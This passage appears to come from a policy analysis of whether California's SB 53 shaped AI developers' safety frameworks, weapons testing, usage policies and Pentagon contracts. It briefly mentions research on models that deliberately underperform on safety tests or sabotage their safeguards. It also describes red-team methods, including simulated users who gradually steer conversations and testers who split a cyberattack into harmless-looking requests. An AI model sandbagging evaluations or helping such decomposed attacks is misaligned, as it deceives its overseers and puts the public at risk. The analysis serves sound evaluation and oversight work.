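OpenAI published its separate compliance framework less than four months later, but it hasn't said that the dispute was the reason. It said the new document applies "relevant parts" of its existing approach to specific legal obligations. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the laws' compute thresholds, so it can cover smaller models that the laws don't.

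Different people are also mainly responsible for each document. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates the compliance framework needs and oversees them. It also chooses the factors for the yearly review, and the first example listed is changes in the law. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the Preparedness Framework. We expect legal changes to reach the compliance framework first and new research to reach the Preparedness Framework first.

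The voluntary policies do not cover more weapons, however. Both set thresholds only for chemical and biological ones.

OpenAI's voluntary policy goes beyond the laws on the behaviour of AI systems. It sets thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and provides for research on models that deliberately do badly on safety tests or sabotage their safeguards. Anthropic's voluntary policy also covers automated research. Both companies were evidently free to address risks that SB 53 doesn't list, but neither chose to add explosives or missiles.

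This is evidence against the idea that developers leave conventional weapons out of their safety frameworks because of SB 53's penalties. It isn't conclusive, because a company that leaves a danger out of one public document may also avoid discussing it in another. Otherwise, a prosecutor or journalist could ask why its lawyers ignored a risk that its researchers considered serious.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

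Google's framework had a domain for harmful manipulation before SB 53 became law. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that version of the framework on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the bill and about ten weeks after the Code came out. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" in some of its existing domains, which changed how it measured certain risks but didn't add a weapon.

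Microsoft's February 2026 revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation, the two risks in the Code that the company's 2025 framework had not treated as domains. SB 53 could explain the addition of loss of control, but not of harmful manipulation. Microsoft's change log mentions both the state laws and the EU rules, so the company may have been preparing for all of them.

Meta is the closest thing to a comparison group because it is subject to SB 53 but hasn't signed the Code. It added loss of control but not manipulation, as we would expect from a company following California's list more than Europe's. But it set no thresholds for nuclear or radiological weapons, so it didn't follow California's list closely.

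Meta is also the only one of the six to describe an attack with conventional weapons in any detail. Its drone scenario shares a phrase with SB 53 but also resembles the Code's entry on controlling physical systems. The Code's signatories had more reason than Meta to act on that entry, but they published nothing similar.

A company that adopts a ready-made list of four risks may spend less time thinking about a fifth. Meta chose risks using its own published criteria, which may have led it to consider drones. This is a guess, since only one company is outside the Code. Meta also makes camera-equipped glasses and has worked on robotics, so its staff may simply have thought more about AI in the physical world.

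### What SB 53 added to METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model framework that developers can copy freely. It sets two versions side by side: one from August, which drew mainly on the EU Code, and one from November, which METR revised for SB 53. The changes show what specialists in these frameworks thought a developer already following the Code would need to add for California.

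The choice of risks changed very little between the two versions. Both always include the Code's four risks and let a developer select others by considering, for example, how much harm they could do and how quickly. In November METR added another consideration, whether the conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A developer could use that to select the risk of a model killing people with armed drones, but not the risk of a model telling someone how to build a bomb, because then the model itself isn't doing the killing.

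METR also added a heading for reports on the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. This changes what a company reports but doesn't affect which weapons it considers.

METR's template kept the same threshold for CBRN weapons, which covers a model whose expert-level guidance makes non-experts much more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR did not lower that figure to match SB 53's 50 deaths or serious injuries, or add radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 also names. It warned that the template might not fully comply with the law.

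METR excludes radiological weapons because it thinks they would probably kill relatively few people. The same argument would exclude many ordinary bombs, but not all, since the Oklahoma City bomb killed more than 100 people. For nuclear weapons, METR argues that AI can't overcome the difficulty of obtaining the material. That argument is much weaker for explosives, which people have often made from ordinary commercial products. Neither version of the threshold mentions explosives, and METR's reasons therefore don't fully justify leaving them out.

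### Developers outside SB 53's reach

If SB 53 were keeping developers from listing more weapons, companies it doesn't cover might have longer lists. Four of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 come from companies that SB 53 probably doesn't require to have a framework. Magic is a small American company that is unlikely to meet the revenue threshold. Cohere, G42 and Naver are based abroad and may not have trained a model above the compute threshold.

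Instead, their lists are among the shortest, and none includes a conventional weapon. But the companies differ from OpenAI or Google in more than their legal position. They have less money for testing, and their models are less capable, so they have less reason to study any weapon. They may also have copied the larger companies' lists and left out parts that seemed irrelevant.

Signing the Code doesn't always change a company's published list. Cohere signed it, but METR found no weapon of any kind in Cohere's policy. The Code's safety chapter may not apply to Cohere, because it covers only developers of models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies worldwide would fall into that group.

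Chinese companies would be a better comparison, since some are large and build strong models. The Future of Life Institute included DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in its comparison but listed no safety framework for any of them. Without a published framework, readers can't tell which weapons a company would have chosen to cover. There is no public example of a large, well-funded developer that writes detailed frameworks and is subject to neither California's nor the EU's rules.

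### Other explanations for the changes

The evidence covers six companies over about a year. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and most of the companies have revised their frameworks once since Newsom signed the law. If Meta added manipulation to its framework next year, the clear division between signatories and non-signatories would disappear.

The companies also copy from one another, and anyone can reuse METR's template, so the five companies that added or kept a domain for manipulation may have made fewer than five independent decisions. Copying could also make the law look more influential than it is. If one company's lawyers decided that the Code's four risks made a good outline, others might have used it because it was convenient.

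Better models are another possible cause, especially of the new domains for loss of control. During this period, companies released models that could work longer without supervision, and a sensible safety team might have added the domain whichever law applied. Better models are a weaker explanation for the addition of manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion when its models were already fairly good at it, and added manipulation only after the Code required an assessment.

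Better models should also have made some conventional weapons more worrying, because a model that can write complex software without help is more useful to someone building a targeting system than the models of 2023 were. Yet the frameworks added no threshold for this risk, which suggests that growing ability alone doesn't lead developers to cover a weapon.

The Code is not wholly independent of the companies either, because its drafters took feedback from AI developers and considered existing international approaches. OpenAI had treated persuasion as a risk in 2023, so Europe may have adopted an idea that came partly from industry and then required OpenAI to adopt it again. European rules can both mirror companies' frameworks and influence them in the same domain.

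The revisions can't show whether SB 53 stopped a company from adding weapons, and no abandoned draft with a threshold for explosives has become public. xAI is the only developer known to have reduced its coverage of conventional violence. It did so in June 2026, and it cites a European law for its new list.

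## What developers test before releasing a model

In September 2026, Anthropic reported weapons tests for one of its most powerful models. The tests measured how much the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, but not with explosives, missiles or armed drones. Anthropic also tests whether its models decline requests about violence, but those results affected how it released the model much less. SB 53 probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because Anthropic divided its tests in much the same way before the law existed.

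### What SB 53 requires at release

When a large developer publishes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, for example in a system card, it must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. In the text that AGORA archives, this duty applies to assessments conducted "pursuant to" the developer's framework. A developer whose framework has no threshold for explosives therefore has no explosives assessment to summarise. If it ran such a test, it could probably choose whether to publish the result.

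The duty to publish starts only when a developer releases a model, and giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count as release. Developers also send California summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Capability tests for biological and chemical weapons

A capability test measures how much a model could help someone misuse it. Anthropic's system cards are a good place to look for such tests because the company publishes a lot. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade of the nine companies it compared. A gap in Anthropic's reports is therefore less likely to mean that the company is reluctant to publish in general.

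Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users have direct access to Mythos, which is less restricted. Anthropic tests the model against thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and its compliance framework.

The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

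Anthropic ran many of the tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests, though it still occasionally refused.

In one set of tests, specialists worked with the model on plans for catastrophic attacks. They rated its help from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.

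In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs teamed up with experts in language models for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

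Anthropic also ran automated tests. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22.

On this evidence, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It ruled out CB-2 partly because the model's original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Under CB-1, the company uses real-time filters, rewards people who find ways around its safeguards, and protects the model against theft. It also restricted access to some advanced biology research, despite ruling out CB-2.

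Anthropic's later models followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion on both thresholds and reports the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer Fable 5.2, one of its November models, to everyone.

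Even the most developed weapons tests depend heavily on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's evidence for the November models and quoted results from two exercises with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agreed that the model hadn't reached CB-2, but he asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind and doubted that the method would detect a dangerous jump in ability in advance.

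The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on conventional, nuclear, or radiological weapons, although Anthropic's compliance framework covers the latter two. Anthropic may have assessed those risks elsewhere or left them to government specialists. Either way, whether SB 53 names a weapon doesn't reliably predict whether Anthropic's system card has a section on it.

### Refusal tests for violent requests

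A refusal test measures whether a model declines or safely redirects a harmful request. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages with requests in 16 areas related to its usage policy. It ran these tests without some of the safeguards it adds in normal use, such as real-time monitoring.

With no additional instructions, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of requests sent through the API, the interface that software developers use, and failed on about 1 in 19. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions, it failed on about 1 in 200.

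The API score was almost two percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes most of the drop to questions about illegal substances, and smaller parts to disordered eating and targeted violence. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the failed responses discouraged drug use but still gave some procedural detail.

These percentages combine all 16 areas, so they don't measure how well the model handles requests about bombs. A model could fail half the explosives questions and still get a high overall score if those questions were a small part of the test. The percentage for targeted violence wouldn't measure this either, because someone can plan violence without asking how to make a weapon.

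Anthropic also tests longer conversations, in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the discussion towards something harmful. Anthropic's policy experts write the user's persona, aims and tactics. Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on violent extremism, biological weapons, and tracking and surveillance. For instance, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

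The test on violent extremism is relevant to conventional weapons because extremists often use guns, vehicles and bombs. But its score is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. A conversation in which the model wrote extremist propaganda would count the same as one in which it explained how to build a bomb, even though the consequences could be very different.

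A high refusal score can also overstate how well a model's safeguards work. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working cyberattacks and never got a complete one from that model alone. But in four sessions, its testers split the task into requests that looked harmless and completed the attack with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable. Refusal tests on conventional weapons could have the same problem, since openly harmful requests wouldn't detect help that a user obtained in pieces.

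### How the two kinds of test affect a release

The capability and refusal tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ in effort as well as purpose.

| | Biological and chemical capability tests | Refusal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much could the model help? | Does the model decline? |
| Rules behind the test | Responsible Scaling Policy and compliance framework | Mainly the usage policy |
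| Model tested | Often a version without the usual safeguards | The finished model, with and without safety instructions |
| Method | Exercises with specialists, and automated science tasks | Single requests and simulated conversations |
| Human effort | Panels of specialists, a 16-hour exercise and work with outside companies | Policy experts who write scenarios and review transcripts |
| Result | Treated as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2 | 94.67% harmless through the API, 99.53% on Claude.ai |
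| Connection to release | Determined safeguards and who could use the less restricted version | Anthropic released the model despite a lower API score than Opus 5's |

Opus 5.5 is another model released after weaker refusal results. It scored slightly below Opus 5 on single harmful requests. In tests where it acted as an agent, writing software or operating a computer, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared.

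Releasing the model may still have been reasonable, because the agent tests left out some safeguards that Anthropic adds in normal use.

### Weapons development as a research risk

Anthropic mentions weapons in general in one of its capability assessments, which concerns models that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic worries about fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

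This description would seem to cover a model that could do most of the work of a missile laboratory, but it would not cover one that helped a single person build a truck bomb, because it is about major research programmes rather than individual attackers.

However, Anthropic assesses this risk through AI research. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 didn't reach the threshold because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress and the model wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. A model that can't replace AI researchers would probably also struggle to replace a team of missile designers, but the skills aren't identical, and Anthropic's stated reasons don't include any results from weapons engineering.

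Independent testing has the same focus. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days, using five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR stressed it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

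Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of this threshold. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing an estimate by METR that AI was already making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to 3 times. If Mowshowitz is right, the model's ability in AI research has brought it to a threshold meant partly for weapons development, but reaching it this way wouldn't show how good the model is at designing weapons.

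### Two explanations for the missing capability tests

One explanation is that the law didn't require tests covering conventional weapons, so a company that wanted to do the minimum had no reason to run them.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and includes tests on disordered eating, political bias and election integrity, as well as an assessment of the model's welfare. SB 53 requires none of these. It does not require tests on explosives either, but that does not explain why Anthropic chose to leave them out when it included so much else.

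Anthropic's practice before SB 53 also counts against this explanation. On 28 August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the law, Anthropic (2025) described assessments tied to its capability thresholds and a separate programme that tested topics in its usage policy. Anthropic gave inciting violence as an example of a risk that this programme might test. Anthropic therefore already reserved its capability thresholds for a few dangers and handled other misuse separately.

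The other explanation is that developers consider the added risk from conventional weapons small or hard to measure. This fits ordinary bombs fairly well, since a model may remove fewer obstacles for a bomber than for someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic says its biological and chemical tests concentrate on catastrophic attacks, which require long processes that are "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure" and have many bottlenecks.

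This justification fits guided missiles less well, because designing them also takes scarce knowledge. Anthropic tests for biological weapons even though they require materials and laboratory work that a model can't supply, so a missile's need for parts and physical testing doesn't explain the different treatment. A better justification is probably that a biological weapon could kill many more people.

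Difficulty of measurement is also a weak reason not to test. The chemists' conflicting ratings suggest that the biological and chemical tests are far from perfect. Anthropic also plans to stop using a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA designs past the screening of companies that make DNA to order, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work. These problems have led Anthropic to change its methods but not to stop testing.

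Researchers could measure how much a model helps with explosives without building anything. One group of novices could write plans with the model's help and another with only ordinary search tools, and experts with security clearances could then grade both sets in private. The difference would estimate what the model adds to public information, which is close to what matters under SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible material. For drones, Meta has already outlined a test in simulation.

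This would be harder for an independent team than for a developer, because the model's refusals could make it look less capable than it is. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training, so this obstacle can be overcome. The outside organisations it credits have worked on other subjects, including virology, cyberattacks and AI research.

AI targeting also appears to be in use already. The Future of Life Institute reports that it featured prominently in the US military campaign against Iran. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. A company that knows so little about the military's use of its model has more reason to test beforehand how reliably the model identifies targets.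 SB 53 gives it little incentive to do so because the law excludes lawful federal activity.

The small risk that models add therefore explains the lack of tests for ordinary bombs better than the law does, but it doesn't fully explain the lack of tests for missiles or targeting. Developers may have kept the categories they started with in 2023 and built their teams of specialists and outside partners around those categories.

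### Other developers and unpublished tests

The Future of Life Institute compared what companies had done to assess risk, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. The grades take account of tests for dangerous capabilities and trials of how much models help people, but they aren't broken down by type of weapon.

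The institute also found that xAI had no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that breached its thresholds. If that is still true, the result of an explosives capability test wouldn't necessarily affect whether xAI releases a model.

Forlini reported that OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework. That framework wouldn't have required a test on explosives, but OpenAI could still have run one, just as Anthropic runs many tests its framework doesn't require.

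Some tests never become public. In 2025 Anthropic said that organisations including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested its models. Any results that government testers have on missile guidance or military targeting may be classified.

Companies withhold results too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) was published in redacted form and discusses the scope of its redactions. A developer that redacts a document required by SB 53 must keep the full text for five years, which could help a later investigation. The law does not require developers to keep records of voluntary tests they never mention.

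## Where developers set rules on conventional and autonomous weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models to develop conventional weapons, although neither has a capability threshold for those weapons. In 2026 Anthropic lost its contracts with the US Department of Defense after refusing to let its Claude models be used in lethal autonomous warfare. So neither company can have left these weapons out of its safety framework by oversight.

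### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from designing, producing or testing weapons and explosives. It also bars them from writing software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and from arming drones or other unmanned vehicles. One rule lists improvised explosive devices alongside biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's compliance framework has a domain for those four types but none for explosives.

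OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) covers weapons in a single line, which bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". The E stands for explosives, which are not part of CBRN, the shorter term that OpenAI's safety frameworks use.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Current version in force since | 12 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Conventional weapons | Covered by a ban on weapons of any kind | Named |
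| Explosives | Named, including improvised devices | Included in "CBRNE" |
| Drones and targeting | Named | Not named, but the ban covers any use of weapons |
| Exceptions | Government contracts, if Anthropic judges the limits and safeguards adequate | Partners that OpenAI approves case by case |

Both policies forbid customers from using a model to help build a vehicle bomb, which SB 53's definition leaves out. Anthropic's policy also clearly forbids using one for the targeting software in the human-run drone attack, which the definition leaves out as well.

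Anthropic had a rule on explosives before SB 53 became law. TechEdt's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* quotes an early version that banned producing or distributing "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" and other systems designed to harm people. The updated rule took effect on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed the bill (Anthropic, 2025). It explicitly added "high-yield explosives" and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

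ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, preserves the text of that clause in its record *Anthropic Usage Policy*. The clause doesn't mention targeting or drones. Anthropic added both in the current version, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a likelier reason for the extra detail than SB 53, which doesn't mention either subject.

OpenAI's rule on weapons is at least a year old. Its *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, has the same words about conventional weapons and CBRNE. SB 53 was a month old at the time, and since the rule includes conventional weapons, the law's definition probably had not led OpenAI's policy staff to think only about CBRN weapons.

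Both companies have also loosened their policies, which now leave room for military customers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that OpenAI banned all "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, Google dropped a similar pledge not to pursue technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. That pledge had applied to Google itself as well as its customers.

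The wording of these two usage policies can't show what Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI forbid in theirs. For three of those companies, their work for the military is more revealing.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US military started using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the court's later opinion.

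In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day Hegseth publicly directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, this label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

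Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit. For example, Amodei said current law leaves loopholes for monitoring people through commercially available data, according to The Decoder. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted autonomous weapons to have oversight and guardrails that it argued don't exist yet.

The government mainly argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote in a comment quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department also claimed a security risk, because Anthropic controls how Claude behaves and could in principle change the model to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised.

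Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation before it. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

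Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted from three earlier cases that the court would probably grant the request. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its work. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, cites the Pentagon's technology chief as saying that 90% of the department's classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic by September.

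When Anthropic refused, it risked a contract worth up to $200 million. It later gave the court evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The maximum fine for breaking a promise in an SB 53 framework is $1 million per violation. Since Anthropic was willing to risk the $200 million contract, it's hard to believe that it kept autonomous weapons out of its framework mainly for fear of the fine.

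A contractual ban takes less work in one way, since Anthropic doesn't have to build tests to maintain it. A threshold for autonomous targeting would need tests, staff and probably military advice, with or without SB 53.

Anthropic also had little reason to put this danger in its compliance framework. The dispute was about what the US military may lawfully do, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity. When Anthropic listed its framework's domains in July 2026, five months after refusing Hegseth's terms, it still did not include autonomous weapons.

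### What OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states as a red line: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

OpenAI's published contract language is narrower. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control for a weapon, the clause doesn't seem to forbid using the system to direct that weapon independently.

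The clause also cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment and senior review of some systems. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.

OpenAI says a later change in the law wouldn't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. But the published weapons clause gives a date only for the directive, and doesn't specify which version of law, regulation or policy applies.

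OpenAI relies on engineering as well as the contract. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters on them and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the contract doesn't allow.

That argument works well for a drone that has lost its radio link. It works less well for a connected drone, because a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to the aircraft. OpenAI's filters and staff would then have to detect that use.

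OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships, part of its usage policy since November 2026, are more explicit about targeting. OpenAI won't support systems that select and engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and human-set limits. But it adds that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People may instead decide in advance what type of target the system can engage, where and for how long.

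So the principles can permit autonomous targeting, but OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate substantial parts of it. Its reviewers should consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it.

This review is the closest thing to a risk assessment for autonomous targeting in either company's published rules, but it examines one customer's proposed system rather than what a new model can do. OpenAI compares the resulting decisions to case law but promises to share them only within the company.

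### The other military suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to use AI on its classified networks with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that it had released almost no details of the terms, writing in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that neither Congress nor the public had meaningful information about contractual guardrails. The Decoder guessed that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI.

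The Intercept sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment. None of the released papers for Google or xAI has such a section, but the government hadn't yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this isn't strong evidence that they accepted fewer limits.

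Two of the documents indicated that the department had asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. OpenAI and the department said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

The original contracts from July 2025 are more relevant to the safety frameworks. In them, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all agreed to provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" and to take part in simulations of real-world scenarios. The stated aims included refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

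Two months before Newsom signed SB 53, four developers had promised a customer that they would consider the risks of military AI. It isn't public whether any of that work dealt with targeting. If it did, the companies may know more about targeting than their frameworks show.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts have included little evidence, and that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

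### What a usage rule doesn't do

A usage policy that prohibits designing weapons applies the same rule to weak and strong models. A developer could therefore train a model far better than its predecessor at designing missile guidance and release it without assessing that ability. If the developer's safety framework treated missile guidance as a risk domain, the developer would have to assess the ability before release and act on the result.

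A developer enforces a usage rule after noticing that somebody has broken it. Anthropic may then warn the customer, slow or limit their access, or close the account. The risk of these penalties might stop a defence start-up from building a product on Claude, since the company would be identifiable, under contract and have something to lose, but a person planning a single bombing would have less reason to worry about losing an account.

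Anthropic also has rules for physical equipment. If a customer lets Claude steer a drone near people without approving each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it at any time. The drone's speed and operating area must have limits that the model can't override. These are sensible precautions against accidents, and they would also make an unsupervised killing less likely. But they wouldn't stop a customer who means to attack a crowd, because they depend on the customer to carry them out.

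Usage rules are also easier to waive for one customer than capability thresholds are. Anthropic can tailor its usage limits for a government agency, and OpenAI can approve a partner for a use it otherwise prohibits. A capability threshold applies to the model, so the test result does not depend on the customer. After measuring the danger, the developer may still give vetted users a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

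Anthropic's extra controls seem to follow the domains in its framework more than the bans in its usage policy. Under the policy, real-time safeguards cover "select domains", and its two examples of programmes for vetted users are in cybersecurity and the life sciences, which both correspond to framework domains. The policy gives no similar example for missiles or explosives, though it bans work on both.

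### How usage rules enter a compliance document

SB 53 mentions usage rules once, where it requires transparency reports to state any "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use.

If Anthropic copied its weapons rules into such a report, the report would mention explosives, armed drones and fire control even if Anthropic had run no tests for those risks. The law only requires the report to summarise the assessments that the framework calls for. Someone searching the report for those words might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had assessed the risks.

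A developer probably doesn't have to list special terms for one military customer, because those terms aren't "generally applicable". A reader could therefore see a ban on targeting software without knowing that an agency had permission to do something similar. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

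Listing a usage rule also carries little legal risk compared with adding a threshold to a safety framework. SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, but it doesn't make them enforce every usage rule they list. A lawyer would have much less reason to object to a rule against making explosives than to a threshold for explosives.

### Whether the law let developers leave the subject there

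The usage policies suggest that developers see a danger in conventional weapons but treat it mainly as a question of permitted use. There is a reasonable case for considering who the customer is before considering how capable the model is, because armies, police forces and arms manufacturers lawfully use and make these weapons every day. By contrast, most countries have renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, so hardly anyone can lawfully ask for help in making one.

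The argument is weaker for a truck bomb, which has no lawful customer. It also doesn't explain why a developer can't both give legitimate users access and test what its models could do for an attacker. Anthropic does both in biology, where it gives special access to some of the field's millions of legitimate researchers.

If this was the developers' reasoning, it weakens the case for anchoring. Anthropic's rule against explosives and its narrow list of risk domains both existed before SB 53, so the company was already treating usage rules and risk domains separately. Since the law took effect, Anthropic has written more about conventional weapons in its usage policy but has not added them to its list of domains. The law's definition evidently didn't stop the company from addressing the subject in public.

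Some critics would not take these rules as signs of real concern. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI were proclaiming red lines long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. She thinks the contracts cast doubt on the supposed limits. Her criticism applies less easily to Anthropic's refusal in February, which lost it the Pentagon's business.

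The other possible inference, that SB 53's silence on these weapons lets developers address them only in usage rules, is correct in one sense. If the law's definition of catastrophic risk included expert help with explosives, a line in the terms of use wouldn't be enough, and a large developer would have to describe in its framework how it assesses that risk, unless it judged the risk too small or remote.

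California's law allows developers to address conventional weapons with only a usage rule, but that doesn't show the law caused any of them to do so. Developers were equally free to stop at a usage rule in 2023, when no state law required a framework. No company is known to have planned tests of whether its models could help with conventional weapons, then settled for a usage rule because California required nothing more.

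Military sales may be a stronger reason to prefer usage rules. OpenAI and Google dropped their broad bans before SB 53 became law, and both signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025. A company that wants to forbid weapons work by the public but allow some by the government needs a rule with exceptions, which a usage policy provides. A published threshold for targeting ability would also be awkward in negotiations with the Pentagon, which might want to buy the same ability that made the model dangerous.
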